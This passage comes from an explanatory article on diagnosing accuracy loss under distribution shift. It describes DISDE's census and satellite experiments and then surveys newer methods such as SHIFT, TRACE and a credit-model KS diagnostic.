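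Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, then tested it in Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. That was correct, because the researchers had created the problem by leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people who look alike in the remaining data have different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model that included education, again trained only in West Virginia, was 70% accurate in Maryland. The improvement fits the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since a useful extra input can raise accuracy without any shift.

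Two other experiments show why the diagnosis matters. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. DISDE attributed most of the fall in accuracy to rare or unseen inputs, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, the loss from familiar but harder inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A team that treated this second case like the first might have paid for a survey it didn't need. Reweighting could not have given older people more weight in the first case, because the training data included nobody over 25.

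DISDE also helped explain why domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a popular remedy, failed on satellite photographs from different years and regions. DANN learns features that look alike in the source and the target. It reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels, and it was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training.

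The size of each part depends on the choice of shared distribution. In the invented example, the changed relation adds 10 points to the error for 60% of the target, or 6 points overall, yet DISDE attributes only 2.7 points to it. Old people make up less of the shared distribution than of the target, so DISDE counts most of the added error as a problem with rare inputs. If the shared density is proportional to the smaller of p and q, which Cai and colleagues also consider, the three parts change from 3.3, 2.7 and 7.5 points to 3, 2 and 8.5. They report that the choice made little difference to their practical conclusions, and that the division between the two parts that come from the inputs can be somewhat arbitrary.

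DISDE does not detect overfitting, which Cai and colleagues exclude by measuring source error on held-out data. It also does not show whether a better model would have coped with the new inputs. It cannot analyse the original running example because the source and target input ranges do not overlap.

### Newer methods

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, with an accuracy of 85% at one hospital and 83% at another. If the whole fall occurred among a tenth of the patients, accuracy in that group fell by 20 points. To use the paper's method, SHIFT, an expert first chooses the smallest group and the smallest decline that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether a change in the inputs, or in the relation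 between inputs and outcome, has caused such a decline in any group. If so, it searches for a few variables that could explain the decline, such as a change in how doctors record certain diseases.

The search for variables keeps every explanation consistent with the data, so with little data it may keep many wrong ones. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to check which are correct.

Lenders face a similar problem when a credit model becomes worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a change in the make-up of the borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to "intrinsic model degradation", which it links to concept drift. Testing in this order keeps a lender from replacing a model just because the mix of applicants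 has changed. But errors in the default records could also cause some of the remaining decline, so a lender should check those records before concluding that the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default has changed.

*TRACE* (2026) addresses the risk that a model retrained on new data will do worse on the old data, called the source. It calculates an upper limit on the change in source error by adding four quantities: a generalisation gap for each of the two models, a measure of how differently they behave, and a penalty for covariate shift. The actual change can be smaller than this limit. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same, so it is unsuitable for diagnosing concept drift.

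All these comparisons need target data, which arrive only after the change. Chou and colleagues' geometric measures can give an earlier warning, but they do not identify the cause. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) criticises the habit of blaming a model's complexity or weak regularisation whenever it fails after deployment. Its bound on the damage multiplies one factor for the arrival of new conditions by another for the model's sensitivity to them, and better training can reduce only the second. For example, a lender cannot make a recession less likely by simplifying its model, but it can choose a model that performs better in a recession and refit it soon after one begins.
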